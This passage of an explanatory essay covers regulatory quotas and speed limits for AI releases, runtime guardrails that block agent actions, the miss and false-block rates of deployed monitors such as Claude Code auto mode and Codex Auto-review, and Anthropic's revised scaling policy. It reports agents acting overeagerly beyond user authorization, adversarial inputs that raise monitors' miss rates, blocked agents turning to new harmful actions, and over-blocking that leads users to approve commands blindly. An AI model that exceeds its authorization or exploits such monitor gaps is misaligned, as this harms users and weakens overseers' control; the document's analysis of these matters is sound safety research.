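A quota of 4.5 with no tax below it achieves this guarantee. If the developer reaches the quota, the result is the same as if the regulator had picked the level. If it stops earlier, it must have learned something bad. The developer worries less about harm than society does, so any news bad enough to stop it would also make society want to stop. Private learning can therefore only help. Society's expected value rises to 36.5 if the developer would recognize a dangerous model at a level of 2, and to 40.5 if it would recognize one before starting.

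A tax below the quota would weaken this argument, because the developer might stop to avoid the tax when society would prefer it to continue. A subsidy for going further does the opposite, encouraging the developer to continue despite bad news. Koh and Sanguanmoo cite the legal scholar Hilary Allen's complaint that financial regulators became "cheerleaders and sponsors" for the firms in their sandboxes, and interpret such support as a subsidy.

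The fee equals the profit the developer would expect if it learned nothing. Information can only raise that expected profit, so the developer is still willing to take part. But in the original version, the fee counts as a gain to the regulator, who therefore sets the quota to maximize the sum of the developer's and society's payoffs. In the example, this raises the quota from 4.5 to about 8.2, where society's expected value before the fee is below 7. If society's payoff already includes the developer's profits, the sum counts them twice. Koh and Sanguanmoo dropped the fee in a November 2025 revision, reasoning that the government could hand the money back, and set the quota by society's expected value alone.

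### Weak optimism and the linear tax

Economists often prefer to tax a harmful activity rather than cap it. In the example, a tax of 8.1 for each tenth of a full release leaves the developer with an expected profit of 0.9l − 0.1l². If the developer learns nothing, it chooses to stop at 4.5, and the tax works as well as the quota.

Suppose the developer learns nothing up to a level of 4.5, but above it some dangerous models show warning signs, and the developer stops if it sees one. Each further step without a warning sign slightly lowers the developer's estimate of the probability that the model is dangerous. Suppose this estimate falls just fast enough to make the next step worth the tax, from 10% at 4.5 to 6.3% at full release. At 6.3%, society would prefer to stop at about 7.4.

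Koh and Sanguanmoo call this weak optimism. The developer updates its beliefs correctly and has good reason to be more confident, but not enough to justify the risk to everyone else. Of 1,000 such models, 100 would be dangerous. The developer would stop 39 of these after a warning and release the other 61 in full. Society's expected value falls to about 10, half what it would have been if the developer had learned nothing.

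Society's expected value under the tax falls without limit as the technology's maximum level rises. With the same payoff formulas, it is about −34 if the maximum is 20 instead of 10, and about −580 if the maximum is 100. A quota of 4.5 still guarantees 20.25. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove more generally that if the developer's preferences are also unknown, and the possible harm outgrows the possible benefit without limit, no rule without a hard limit can guarantee any minimum value. If the regulator knows the developer's preferences, a tax that rises steeply enough can also prevent unlimited losses.

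Even a small difference in caution between a developer and society may matter. In one example, a beneficial technology raises consumption exponentially and a harmful one lowers it at the same rate. Society's aversion to risk, measured by the curvature γ that Jones uses, is 2. If the developer's is 1.6, society's worst expected payoff levels off at about −3 as the technology grows, but if it is 1.4, that payoff falls without limit.

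Weak optimism is most plausible for rare, sudden disasters, because a long period without one is weak evidence of safety. AI companies often argue that gradual release lets them learn. Koh and Sanguanmoo respond that "a little learning is dangerous" when the learner gains more from continuing than society does. This problem does not arise in Acemoglu and Lensman's model, where everyone learns the same things at the same time.

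Quotas do less well in other worst-case models. Kang (2026), in *Prices vs. Quantities*, studies a regulator who knows the average harm from consuming a good but not which consumers cause the most. A ceiling on consumption is best in that case, but a uniform tax can be better if the regulator also knows whether the consumers who most want the good do more or less harm than others. In the setting of *Robust Procurement* (2025), price and quantity regulation have the same worst-case guarantee. The case for a quota on AI therefore depends on private learning and on losses that could grow much faster than benefits, rather than on a general advantage of quotas under uncertainty.

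### A quota that moves with the evidence

The best quota also changes as the regulator learns. At each level, the regulator uses what it knows and expects to learn to decide whether society would gain from going further. In the example, if new evidence lowers the regulator's estimate of danger from 10% to 5% and the regulator expects to learn nothing more, the quota rises from 4.5 to 9.5. If the estimate rises to 20%, the quota falls to 2. A developer that has already reached 4.5 cannot go back, so the regulator can only freeze the level there.

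A regulator that expects to learn from a larger release should set its initial quota somewhat above 4.5, because it can still stop the developer if the news is bad. It should change the quota only in response to its own evidence, not the developer's confidence, because it cannot distinguish a developer with strong evidence of safety from one that is only weakly optimistic. Test results that the regulator can check become part of its own evidence.

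Koh and Sanguanmoo's closest real example is drug trials, in which companies give a new drug to more people in each phase. The company can halt a trial at any time, and the regulator can refuse to let the drug enter the next phase. Koh and Sanguanmoo consider AI harder to learn about, since nobody knows how much tests on the next model will show about later ones. A regulator may therefore have to pay for its own research to get any evidence for adjusting the quota.

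### Speed limits

In the quota model, learning comes mainly from raising the level. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) adds learning by waiting, so some dangers come to light only with time. In each period, the developer chooses a level at least as high as the last, and payoffs accumulate.

The best rule is now an adaptive speed limit. The regulator works out the path it would follow if it controlled the technology itself, and caps the developer in each period at the level on that path. The developer pays nothing below the cap. In one period, the developer can grow only by the gap between its current level and the next cap. The limit is adaptive because the caps depend on what the regulator has learned.

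Here is a version with two periods and no discounting. The payoffs from the example now arrive in each period, and the chance of danger is again 10%. Between the periods, the regulator sees a test that every safe model passes and half of all dangerous ones fail. If l₁ and l₂ are the levels in the first period and after a pass, and the level stays at l₁ after a failure, society's expected total is

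(9l₁ − l₁²) + (9l₂ − 0.5l₂²) − 0.5l₁².

The last term is the continuing harm from a model that fails the test but is already in use. The total is largest when l₁ is 3 and l₂ is 9.

| Rule | Cap in period 1 | Cap after a pass | Cap after a failure | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed cap | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 40.5 |
| Same start, then revised | 4.5 | 9 | 4.5 | 50.6 |
| Speed limit | 3 | 9 | 3 | **54** |

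The regulator starts below 4.5 because anything released in the first period stays in use if the test goes badly. It allows the level to triple after a pass.

The totals assume that the developer has no private information and always grows to the cap. The proof that 54 is also the guarantee begins, as before, by showing that no rule can guarantee more, because the developer may know only what the regulator knows. The harder part is accounting for a developer that grows more slowly than the cap allows. By holding back, it can stay small if bad news arrives later, but society loses some benefits in the meantime.

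Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that society's gain from such a delay is at least a fixed positive multiple of the developer's. The developer delays only when it expects to gain, so society cannot lose on average. For example, if the developer privately finds that the chance of danger is 50% and expects to know the truth by the second period, its best first level is 2.5 instead of 3. Holding back gains the developer 0.25 and society 25.

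Koh and Sanguanmoo also allow for safety research during the wait. In their model, a harmful technology can become beneficial at some rate, which may be lower once the technology is in wide use. The regulator plans the path with this possibility in mind, and a speed limit is still the best rule.

### Keeping to the rule later

A restraint is time-consistent if the regulator never has a reason to replace it partway through. More exactly, there is no point at which another rule would do at least as well from then on, whatever the developer knows and wants, and better in some cases. The fixed cap in the table is not time-consistent, because once a model has passed, a regulator who promised to hold the cap at 4.5 would do better to raise it to 9. The speed limit already includes that increase.

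A developer might also hold back on purpose to win softer terms, as a customer waits for a shop to cut its prices. This does not work against a speed limit, because if the developer stops below the cap, the regulator should infer that the developer has bad news, and this gives the regulator no reason to loosen the terms.

Some other rules offer the same guarantee but promise the developer a bonus for growing up to the cap. If the developer pauses halfway, the regulator would rather cancel the bonus, because it encourages the developer to continue despite whatever made it pause. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that every rule with the best guarantee, other than the plain speed limit, can tempt the regulator to change it later, unless its extra payments do not affect anyone's choices. The proof assumes a finite number of possible levels.

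This is a fairly weak test of whether a government will keep to a rule, because it leaves out politics. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, recounts that the United States used export controls to shut off access to Anthropic's leading models in June 2026 and withdrew the controls less than three weeks later. A speed limit removes one reason for the regulator to change its mind but does not protect the rule from lobbying or a change of priorities.

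### Part expected value, part worst case

The quota and the speed limit both combine expected-value and worst-case reasoning. The regulator sets the cap by its own expected value, using a single probability of danger, and considers the worst case only over what the developer knows and wants. Under pure maximin, the regulator would also assume that the model is dangerous and set the quota at zero. Koh and Sanguanmoo acknowledge some tension in using probabilities for one kind of uncertainty but not the other.

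Disagreements about the probability of danger therefore remain, and may matter more than in the release table, where estimates of 5% and 50% both lead to limited release. With an adjustable quota and no further learning, an estimate of 5% leads to a quota of 9.5, close to full release, while an estimate of 50% leads to a quota of 0.5.

The quota can also lower society's expected value, from 90 to 40.5 if the developer learns the truth before it starts. Koh and Sanguanmoo offer two reasons to think the loss is usually small. First, a regulator that learns quickly soon raises the quota on a safe technology. Second, if the regulator learns slowly but is very unsure what the developer will learn and want, maximizing expected value would also require a hard limit. The second reason is weaker, because that limit could be very different from the quota.

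### Where the assumptions may fail

The models treat an industry as a single developer, and represent a race between firms by making that developer more willing to take risks. A quota on each firm is not enough if harm depends on the firms' combined scale. Two developers that each stop at 4.5 reach a combined scale of 9, where society's expected value is zero. The regulator would have to cap the total and divide it between the firms.

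It cannot do this for a foreign rival. Many people in Washington believe that China will not regulate its AI industry, and that American rules would therefore be unilateral disarmament. Another article in Lawfare replies that China has regulated AI since 2021, and that public services there must pass a security assessment before deployment. This is a good answer to the claim that Chinese companies face no rules, but a security assessment does not necessarily limit a model's scale.

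A cap also has to be set on something measurable, and computing power is easier to measure than danger. But if training becomes twice as efficient and the quota stays at 4.5 in the old units, the true level is again 9. Koh and Sanguanmoo extend the quota to several measures at once, such as computing power and number of users, but only for a regulator that does not learn.

Breaking the cap must also be unprofitable for the developer. In the example, a developer that goes from 4.5 to full release expects to gain about 41.5. If the regulator detects only one violation in five, the fine must be more than 207 to deter that developer. A developer that is sure its model is safe expects to gain 55, which requires a fine above 275. No finite fine deters every possible developer, so the guarantee requires a limit that the developer cannot pay to exceed.

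Koh and Sanguanmoo also assume that the developer is never more cautious than society. A company that gets a twentieth of the benefits but bears a tenth of the losses would stop at 2.25 even without bad news, and society's expected value would be about 15 instead of 20.25. This could happen with a model that is useful mainly for basic research, where most of the benefits go to other people.

Above all, the regulator's own beliefs must be sound. If the evidence supports a 30% chance of danger and the regulator assumes 10%, a quota of 4.5 has an expected value of about −29. If the evidence supports 1%, the same quota gives up more than half of the 89 that society could expect from full release. Koh and Sanguanmoo accept that regulators may set limits too high or too low, and leave the right level to democratic debate. They think the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in large AI experiments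 looks premature in hindsight, because more powerful systems have not caused significant harm. But in their own model, a period without harm may justify only slightly more optimism.

*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) doubts that governments can forecast technology well enough to regulate it early, and warns that companies may capture the regulator. It favors letting the law develop through court decisions. This avoids a badly placed cap, but courts mostly act after someone has been harmed. Koh and Sanguanmoo object that rules based on the true outcome work only once a technology has grown enough to reveal whether it is harmful, and by then a dangerous one may have done the damage the rules were meant to prevent.

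## Runtime limits on single actions

A developer that stays within its quota can still sell an AI agent that deletes the wrong files. Runtime limits address that risk by checking each action the agent proposes. A guardrail estimates the chance that the action will cause harm and blocks it if the estimate is above a threshold. The choice between expected-value and worst-case reasoning affects both the threshold and the estimate.

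### Setting the threshold

The break-even formula for releases, G/(G + L), also works for actions. If wrongly blocking a deletion wastes one minute and repairing a wrong deletion takes 99 minutes, G is 1 and L is 99. Under the expected-value rule, the guardrail should then block the deletion when the chance of harm exceeds 1%.

Some limits can be enforced without estimating anything. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) describes an assistant that may not transfer more than a fixed sum to any recipient in a day. A program can add up the transfers and stop any that would exceed the limit, which rules out the worst case without blocking anything legitimate. A rule against emailing personal data to strangers is harder to apply, because an automated judge has to decide whether a message contains personal data and may be wrong.

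Ray also proves that blocking cannot enforce every rule. Suppose a confirmation must eventually follow each payment. When the agent proposes a payment, nobody knows whether the confirmation will come, and once the money has been sent, it is too late to block the payment. A guardrail could prevent violations only by stopping legitimate payments too.

### Averaging theories or using the most alarming one

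To estimate the chance of harm, a guardrail needs a theory of how the world works, and several may fit the evidence equally well. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, imagine a committee whose members each hold one of these theories. One member is right, but nobody knows which. Averaging their estimates works if most members agree with the correct one, but may give a figure that is far too low if the correct member is in the minority. Using the highest estimate is safer, because the correct one cannot exceed it.

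In practice some theories are more plausible than others. Bayes' rule gives each theory a weight proportional to its initial weight, or prior, multiplied by the probability it gave to the data. Suppose that an agent wants to delete a folder, and that three theories remain:

| Theory | Weight | Chance that deletion causes harm |
|---|---|---|
| The files are temporary copies | 0.90 | 0.001 |
| A colleague still uses some of them | 0.08 | 0.02 |
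| They are a customer's only records | 0.02 | 0.6 |

The average is

0.90 × 0.001 + 0.08 × 0.02 + 0.02 × 0.6 = 0.0145.

More than four-fifths of this comes from the least likely theory.

The cautious alternative uses the highest estimate among the plausible theories, so it needs a rule for what counts as plausible. Bengio and colleagues rank the theories by weight and admit a theory when

its weight ≥ α × (its weight + the weights of all theories ranked above it),

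where α is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the level of caution. The top theory always qualifies. The colleague theory qualifies if α is at most 0.08/0.98, or about 0.082, and the customer theory if α is at most 0.02. With α = 0.1 the cautious estimate is therefore 0.001, with α = 0.05 it is 0.02, and with α = 0.01 it is 0.6.

| Estimate | Chance of harm | Threshold of 1% | Threshold of 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
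| Average | 1.45% | Block | Allow |
| Most alarming theory, α = 0.1 | 0.1% | Allow | Allow |
| Most alarming theory, α = 0.05 | 2% | Block | Allow |
| Most alarming theory, α = 0.01 | 60% | Block | Block |

A lower α means more caution. At α = 0.1, the method meant to be cautious is less cautious than averaging, because it drops both alarming theories while the average still gives them some weight. The estimated chance of harm can also jump from 2% to 60% when α falls from 0.021 to 0.019, although the evidence has not changed.

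This method is a form of maxmin expected utility in which α determines the set of probabilities. As α approaches zero, the set grows to include every theory with any weight. Even then, the method is less cautious than pure maximin, which would treat the deletion as certain to cause harm if harm were possible at all.

### Bounds for independent and dependent data

Bengio and colleagues prove two main kinds of guarantee that the cautious estimate is at least as high as the true chance of harm. The simpler kind assumes that the observations are independent draws from a fixed source, such as past actions sampled at random from a large log. The weight of the true theory then approaches 1 as the data grow, provided its prior is not zero.

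In this case the guardrail does not need α. It picks the theory with the largest product of weight and chance of harm, and uses that theory's chance of harm as its estimate. In the deletion example the products are 0.0009, 0.0016 and 0.012, so it picks the customer theory and estimates a 0.6 chance of harm.

The proof is short. Call the true theory T and the selected one S, and suppose there are enough data for T to have the largest weight. Then

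weight(T) × harm(S) ≥ weight(S) × harm(S) ≥ weight(T) × harm(T).

The left inequality holds because T has the largest weight, and the right one holds because S has the largest product. Dividing by weight(T) shows that harm(S) is at least harm(T).

The theorem does not specify how many observations are enough, and the bound can fail before that number is reached. Suppose the temporary-copies theory predicted harm with a probability of 0.1 instead of 0.001. Its product would be 0.09, the largest of the three, so the guardrail would estimate 0.1. If the files were really a customer's only records, the true chance of harm would be six times that estimate.

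An agent's data are rarely independent, because its actions depend on what it learned earlier. Without independence, the weight of the true theory may never approach 1. But Bengio and colleagues show that, with probability at least 1 − δ, this weight never falls below δ times its prior, however long the agent runs. The proof treats 1 divided by the true theory's weight like the price of a stock that nobody can expect to profit from holding. The chance that such a price ever rises to 1/δ times its starting value is at most δ, since otherwise a buyer could profit on average by waiting to sell at that price.

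This leads to the guarantee for the plausible set. If

α < δ × (prior of the true theory),

then with probability at least 1 − δ the set contains the true theory at every step, and the highest estimate in the set is never too low. If each of the three theories about the folder had a prior of 1/3, α = 0.01 would give a guarantee of about 97%, α = 0.05 about 85% and α = 0.1 only about 70%. With 1,000 equally likely theories, a 97% guarantee would require α to be below 0.00003. Nobody knows the prior of the true theory in a realistic case, so a developer cannot calculate the right α and has to choose one.

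Bengio and colleagues also give a weaker bound that needs no plausible set. This bound is the largest product of weight and harm, divided by δ times the prior of the true theory. In the example, with δ = 0.03, it is 0.012/0.01 = 1.2, which rules nothing out because a probability cannot exceed 1.

A low α has another advantage when the guardrail learns about harm from records that might become unreliable. One theory may predict when harm occurs, and another may predict when the records will show it. They make the same predictions as long as the records are accurate, so the data cannot distinguish them. If α is low enough, the plausible set contains both. A guardrail that counts tampering with the records as harm can then block the first attempt.

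New evidence can quickly reduce the caution. If a similar deletion turned out to be harmless, the weight of the customer theory would fall from 0.02 to about 0.008. At α = 0.01 the theory would no longer qualify, and the estimate would drop from 60% to 2%. But a guardrail that blocks such deletions also prevents anyone from gathering that evidence.

### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested these guardrails on a bandit, a standard problem in which an agent repeatedly chooses among actions with unknown rewards. Each of the ten actions had a known list of ten features, and a hidden list determined which features brought a reward. The agent started by treating all 1,024 possible hidden lists as equally likely and updated its beliefs after each reward. An episode lasted up to 25 steps, but if a reward exceeded a certain level, the bandit exploded and the episode ended. The most rewarding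 actions were therefore also the most dangerous, as can happen when a company's profits conflict with safety.

The experiment ran 10,000 episodes with each of four kinds of guardrail, at several thresholds. The first averaged over the theories, the second used the largest product of weight and harm, and the third used the plausible set with different values of α. The fourth was given the true theory, to show what a guardrail with perfect knowledge could achieve. An episode ended if the guardrail rejected all 10 actions.

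| Guardrail | Deaths | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| True theory (cheating) | Near zero at low thresholds, many at 10% | Generally higher than with averaging |
| Average | Zero at low thresholds, many at higher ones | Generally lower than with the true theory |
| Plausible set, α near 1 | Many | High, until early deaths reduce it |
| Plausible set, middle α | Similar to averaging | Similar to averaging |
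| Plausible set, α near 0 | Few | Low, because it blocks almost everything |
| Largest product | Few | Low |

The cautious guardrails prevented deaths mainly by stopping the agent from doing anything. At intermediate values of α, using the plausible set sometimes worked better than averaging and sometimes worse. In this experiment, the cautious method had no clear advantage over a plain average with a low threshold.

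The guarantee is little help in choosing α here. Each hidden list has a prior of 1/1,024, so the theorem guarantees nothing once α is above about 0.001. The estimates were too high much more often than the theorem requires, but a guardrail with a large α usually underestimated the danger of actions with a true harm probability of 50%. Most of its overestimates were for safer actions, where they did less to prevent deaths.

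Even the cheating guardrail allowed many deaths at a threshold of 10%, because small risks add up over many actions. A threshold that looks strict for one action can therefore allow a high total risk. If every action has a 10% chance of causing an explosion, the chance of at least one explosion in 25 steps is 1 − 0.9²⁵, or about 93%. An agent that takes 1,000 actions a day, each with a 0.1% chance of harm, has about a 63% chance of causing harm that day.

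The bandit is also much simpler than a real agent's surroundings. A computer can update 1,024 theories exactly, but a guardrail for a coding agent would have to approximate a vast number of them with a neural network. Bengio and colleagues list the errors of that approximation as an open problem. They also list limiting overcaution, and suggest that a mentor who demonstrates harmless behavior might help with it.

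### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) ask why anyone should trust the AI that makes the estimates. They propose a predictor trained only to estimate how likely statements are to be true. Its training data distinguish facts, such as measurements, from people's claims, so that the predictor learns to explain what people say instead of imitating it. The training never rewards an answer for what happens after someone uses it. They want the predictor to be able to forecast the effects of its answers without having learned to steer them.

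The 2026 guardrail compares the chance of harm if the system goes ahead, p₁, with the chance if it holds back, p₀. It blocks when

ln[p₁/(1 − p₁)] − ln[p₀/(1 − p₀)] ≥ α.

The log-odds of p is ln[p/(1 − p)]. Here α is the largest increase in log-odds that the guardrail permits, and is unrelated to which theories are plausible. The estimates are averages over theories, and the developer sets α low enough to allow for errors in these averages.

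Comparing the two probabilities prevents the guardrail from blocking an action because of harm that would happen anyway. Minimax regret has the same advantage in the example of the careless rival, where the loss was the same under every option. But when harm is rare, the change in log-odds depends on the relative increase in its probability. Suppose α is 0.5. An action that raises the chance of harm from 0.001% to 0.002% increases the log-odds by about 0.69, so the guardrail blocks it. An action that raises the chance from 50% to 51% adds 1,000 times as much expected harm, but the guardrail allows it because the log-odds increase by only about 0.04. A developer who cares about expected losses would need a different threshold for each level of background risk.

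The rule also assumes that holding back is the safe choice. This is reasonable when the system answers questions, but an agent that stops halfway through moving a database may leave it unusable. Bengio and colleagues say such cases need a separate analysis and a conservative fallback action.

Their main theorem concerns the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor, one whose errors would let serious harm past the guardrail over a whole deployment. It states that

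chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R.

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors among randomly initialized ones with similar training losses. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance of training a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million.

Nobody can calculate either number directly, so the theorem is only as convincing as the argument that both are small. The argument is that serious harm requires many coordinated errors, which are unlikely to arise by chance and which training does not reward. In one example, a predictor guarding a mental-health chatbot has to misjudge 100 messages to each of 100 users. If 1% of predictors made each error and the errors were independent, the share that made all of them would be 10^−20,000. Bengio and colleagues offer this only as an illustration, and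 the errors are probably not independent, since one mistaken belief about vulnerable people could cause thousands of them at once.

The theorem does not cover uncoordinated mistakes caused by too little data, or people who misuse an honest predictor. It also requires a limit on the risk of the whole deployment, because many individually acceptable answers could together do serious damage. One solution is a risk budget that shrinks with each release, but the paper leaves the details to future work.

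### False blocks and misses

Whatever method produces the estimate, a guardrail can err by blocking a harmless action (a false block) or letting a harmful one through (a miss). Lowering the threshold generally reduces misses but increases false blocks.

Ray applies a classical result from statistics, the Neyman–Pearson lemma, to find the best possible trade-off. For any tolerated miss rate there is a lowest achievable rate of false blocks, and a guardrail reaches it by blocking when the ratio

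(probability of this evidence if the action is harmful) / (probability of this evidence if it is harmless)

is high enough. These lowest rates form a curve, or frontier. Combining several judges cannot bring a guardrail below the frontier if they all use the same information. Better information can.

Anthropic measured the trade-off in a guardrail for Claude Code, its coding agent. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a fast check that errs on the side of blocking, followed by a slower one that reasons about whatever the fast check flagged. The company measured false blocks on 10,000 real actions by its employees' agents and misses on 52 real cases of overeager behavior, in which an agent went beyond what the user had authorized.

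| Guardrail | False blocks | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Fast check alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both checks | 0.4% | 17% |

Suppose 10 of every 10,000 actions are harmful. The fast check alone would stop about 849 harmless actions and miss 0.7 harmful ones on average, while both checks together would stop 40 and miss 1.7. The second check avoids about 809 false blocks in exchange for roughly one extra miss. An expected-value planner should drop it only if a miss is at least about 780 times as bad as a false block. If one action in 10,000 is harmful, the ratio rises to about 7,800. Both ratios are rough because the full system's miss rate was estimated from only 52 cases and could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

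A false block does little harm in this system, because the agent receives the reason and usually finds another way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent stops and the user takes over. Withholding a model because of a false alarm, by contrast, may delay its benefits for months. This large difference justifies a much lower threshold for blocking an action than for blocking a release.

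In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the guardrail detected the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who asks an agent to tidy up a proposed code change may not have agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Anthropic also found that the guardrail did worse on overeager actions when it could read the agent's own messages and the results of its commands. Extra information may distract or persuade a real judge, even though it can never hurt the best possible judge, which is the one Ray's frontier describes.

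### What a conformal certificate promises

A developer may want a guarantee about the miss rate instead of a measurement. Conformal calibration provides one by choosing the threshold from labelled examples of harmful actions. The judge gives each example a suspicion score, and the guardrail blocks anything that scores at or above the threshold. If there are n examples and k of them score below the threshold, the developer picks the highest threshold for which

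(k + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ δ,

where δ is the miss rate the developer will tolerate. The extra 1 stands for the next harmful action, which nobody has seen yet. If that action comes from the same source as the examples, its score is equally likely to take any place in the ranking. The guarantee therefore holds without any assumption about how the scores are distributed.

The formula also sets a minimum number of harmful examples. Even with no misses, the left side is 1/(n + 1), so a 5% limit requires at least 19 examples and a 1% limit at least 99. With fewer, the only threshold that satisfies the guarantee blocks everything.

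Ray's experiment tested 23 AI judges on 132 short instructions, 35 of them harmful. Each calibration used half of the data, which included only 17 or 18 harmful instructions, so few that at a 5% limit every judge had to block everything. At a 10% limit, a judge built on the open model Gemma-2-9B missed 1% of harmful instructions but blocked 78% of harmless ones. At 20% it missed about 14%, but the margin of error extended to 26%, so the data did not confirm that it met the limit. The instructions lacked the context a deployed guardrail would have, which probably made them harder to judge.

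Longer tasks need more data. If an agent takes H actions, Ray limits the miss rate for each action to δ/H, so that the chance of any miss during the task is at most δ. For a 5% limit over 50 actions, the limit per action is 0.1%, which requires at least 999 harmful examples. A developer who calibrates on whole tasks doesn't have to divide by H, but the labelled tasks must then resemble future ones.

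The certificate is an average over possible sets of examples and future actions, so a developer who draws unusually easy examples may have a miss rate above δ. It also puts no limit on false blocks. Most importantly, it applies only if future harmful actions resemble the labelled ones, which an adversary can prevent. Ray shows that the limit then weakens from δ to δ + Hη, where η is the most by which the adversary can raise the miss rate for one action. In a test of manipulated inputs, the miss rate rose by 20 to 60 percentage points for 8 of 11 judges. With an η of 20 points, the limit guarantees nothing for a task of five actions because it exceeds 100%.

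### When blocking changes what the agent does next

The frontier and the certificate treat the agent's proposals as fixed. A real agent reacts to being blocked, and two agents that behave identically without a guardrail may react differently. One may give up after its first blocked action, while the other proposes a new harmful one. Ray proves that no amount of data from agents running without a guardrail can distinguish the two, even though the second needs more blocking.

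To measure the effect, Ray ran an agent through 949 tasks without a guardrail and again with each of two.

| Guardrail | Actions blocked | Successful attacks | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 45 of 949 | 25.4% |
| Smaller model, strict | 78% | 4 of 949 | 18.0% |
| Larger model, lenient | 12% | 30 of 949 | 24.3% |

The strict guardrail prevented most attacks, but it blocked more than three-quarters of all actions and lowered task completion by about 7 percentage points. The lenient one had little effect on completion, and its reduction in attacks was not statistically significant.

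In a separate comparison of 389 tasks, 34 attacks succeeded only without the strict guardrail and 5 succeeded only with it. For the lenient guardrail, the numbers were 29 and 22. Blocking therefore seems to have led the agent into some attacks it would otherwise have avoided, though part of the difference may come from randomness in the agent's behavior.

A guardrail can reduce this problem by using the full history of the session. In a two-step model of an agent that tries again after a block, Ray calculated the lowest expected cost of blocking at a 5% risk of harm. It was 0.55 for a guardrail that used the full history and 1.14 for one that applied the same threshold at each step.

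### Over-blocking in deployed safeguards

Companies have published much lower blocking rates for the guardrails they sell than the 78% in Ray's tests. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, works inside a sandbox, a restricted area where it can do little damage, and a second AI reviews its requests to act outside it. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) breaks down 10,000 actions inside the company. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox, and the reviewer checked the other 720 and denied 7. After four of the denials the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it asked the user.

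*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham et al., 2026) reports a refusal rate of 0.05% for a system that screens conversations with a chatbot. Like Claude Code's guardrail, the system runs a check that uses little compute on all traffic and one that uses more on whatever looks suspicious.

| Safeguard | Published blocking rate | What the rate counts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code auto mode | 0.4% | Harmless actions blocked |
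| Codex Auto-review | 0.9% | Requests to leave the sandbox denied |
| Codex Auto-review | 0.07% | All actions denied |
| Constitutional Classifiers++ | 0.05% | Production traffic refused |

Only the Claude Code figure is a false-block rate. The others also include correct refusals, so their false-block rates may be lower. The large difference between the two Codex rates comes from the sandbox, which lets most actions run without review. Blocking rates also don't measure misses. Trębacz and colleagues found that Auto-review missed 9.7% of invented cases of overeager behavior, and they warn users not to treat it as a guarantee of security.

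A small false-block rate per action can affect many sessions. At 0.4% per action, about one session in ten would contain a false block if each session had 26 checked actions and the errors were independent. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that about 10% of sessions at one customer, the payroll company Gusto, included a denial. The company takes this as evidence that the guardrail is useful, but the figure does not show how many of the denials were correct.

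Anthropic chose a far stricter limit for biology. According to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, Anthropic launched its Fable 5 model with almost all biology questions blocked, because misuse could be catastrophic. It expected to block many harmless questions, and it sent all blocked questions to a less capable model. This is close to worst-case reasoning, but biologists lost less because they still got an answer. The restriction also allowed Anthropic to release Fable 5 for everything else, so it worked much like the limited release in the release table.

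Over-blocking can cause harm when a person has to deal with each block. Trębacz and colleagues report that frustrated users turn off the protections or approve commands they do not understand. Anthropic found that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests, and tested how carefully people read them by showing 1,053 paid testers one clearly dangerous command each. The testers stopped 13.6% of them, while the automatic guardrail stopped 89%. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual. But they also became less careful over time, stopping about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. A guardrail that refers more actions to a person may therefore stop fewer of the harmful ones.

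## Pause rules that companies and governments have written

A guardrail can block a command in seconds, but decisions about training or releasing a model take longer, and the written rules for making them are less exact. Few of these rules contain a probability. Some require a developer to rule out a catastrophe, others require it to show that a model's benefits justify its risks, and a few impose a fixed wait.

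### How Anthropic changed its commitment to pause

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023 and built it on if-then commitments. If a model reached a certain capability, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon, the company had to apply a stricter set of safeguards, which it called an AI Safety Level (ASL). In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risks "below acceptable levels". Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, describe this as a commitment to pause development.

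The old commitment left a model's benefits out of the decision. If the developer in the release table treats any loss above 100 units as unacceptable, it cannot release the model in full, however unlikely the danger or large the gains. Unlike a developer who follows maximin, it can still choose a limited release, where the loss is at most 60. With a limit of 50, it would have to hold the model, so the decision depends on who sets the limit.

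Version 3, which took effect in February 2026, replaced this commitment. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) explained that the capability thresholds were much more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial did not settle the question, partly because more powerful models are available by the time such studies end. The same month, Anthropic (2026) reported that ruling out that a model had reached its threshold for automated AI research required more subjective judgments than it would like.

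Anthropic also doubted that it could meet the higher safety levels alone. It cited a report in which the research organization RAND described security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible". Governments had also done less than the company had hoped.

The main reason Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives against pausing alone is competition. If one developer paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledges that this hasn't happened yet but thinks it is likely enough to prepare for.

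### What Anthropic now weighs

Under version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months that explains whether the benefits of its models justify their risks. The chief executive and a designated safety officer make the decision. Anthropic still has stricter recommendations for the whole industry, which call for a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but it says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

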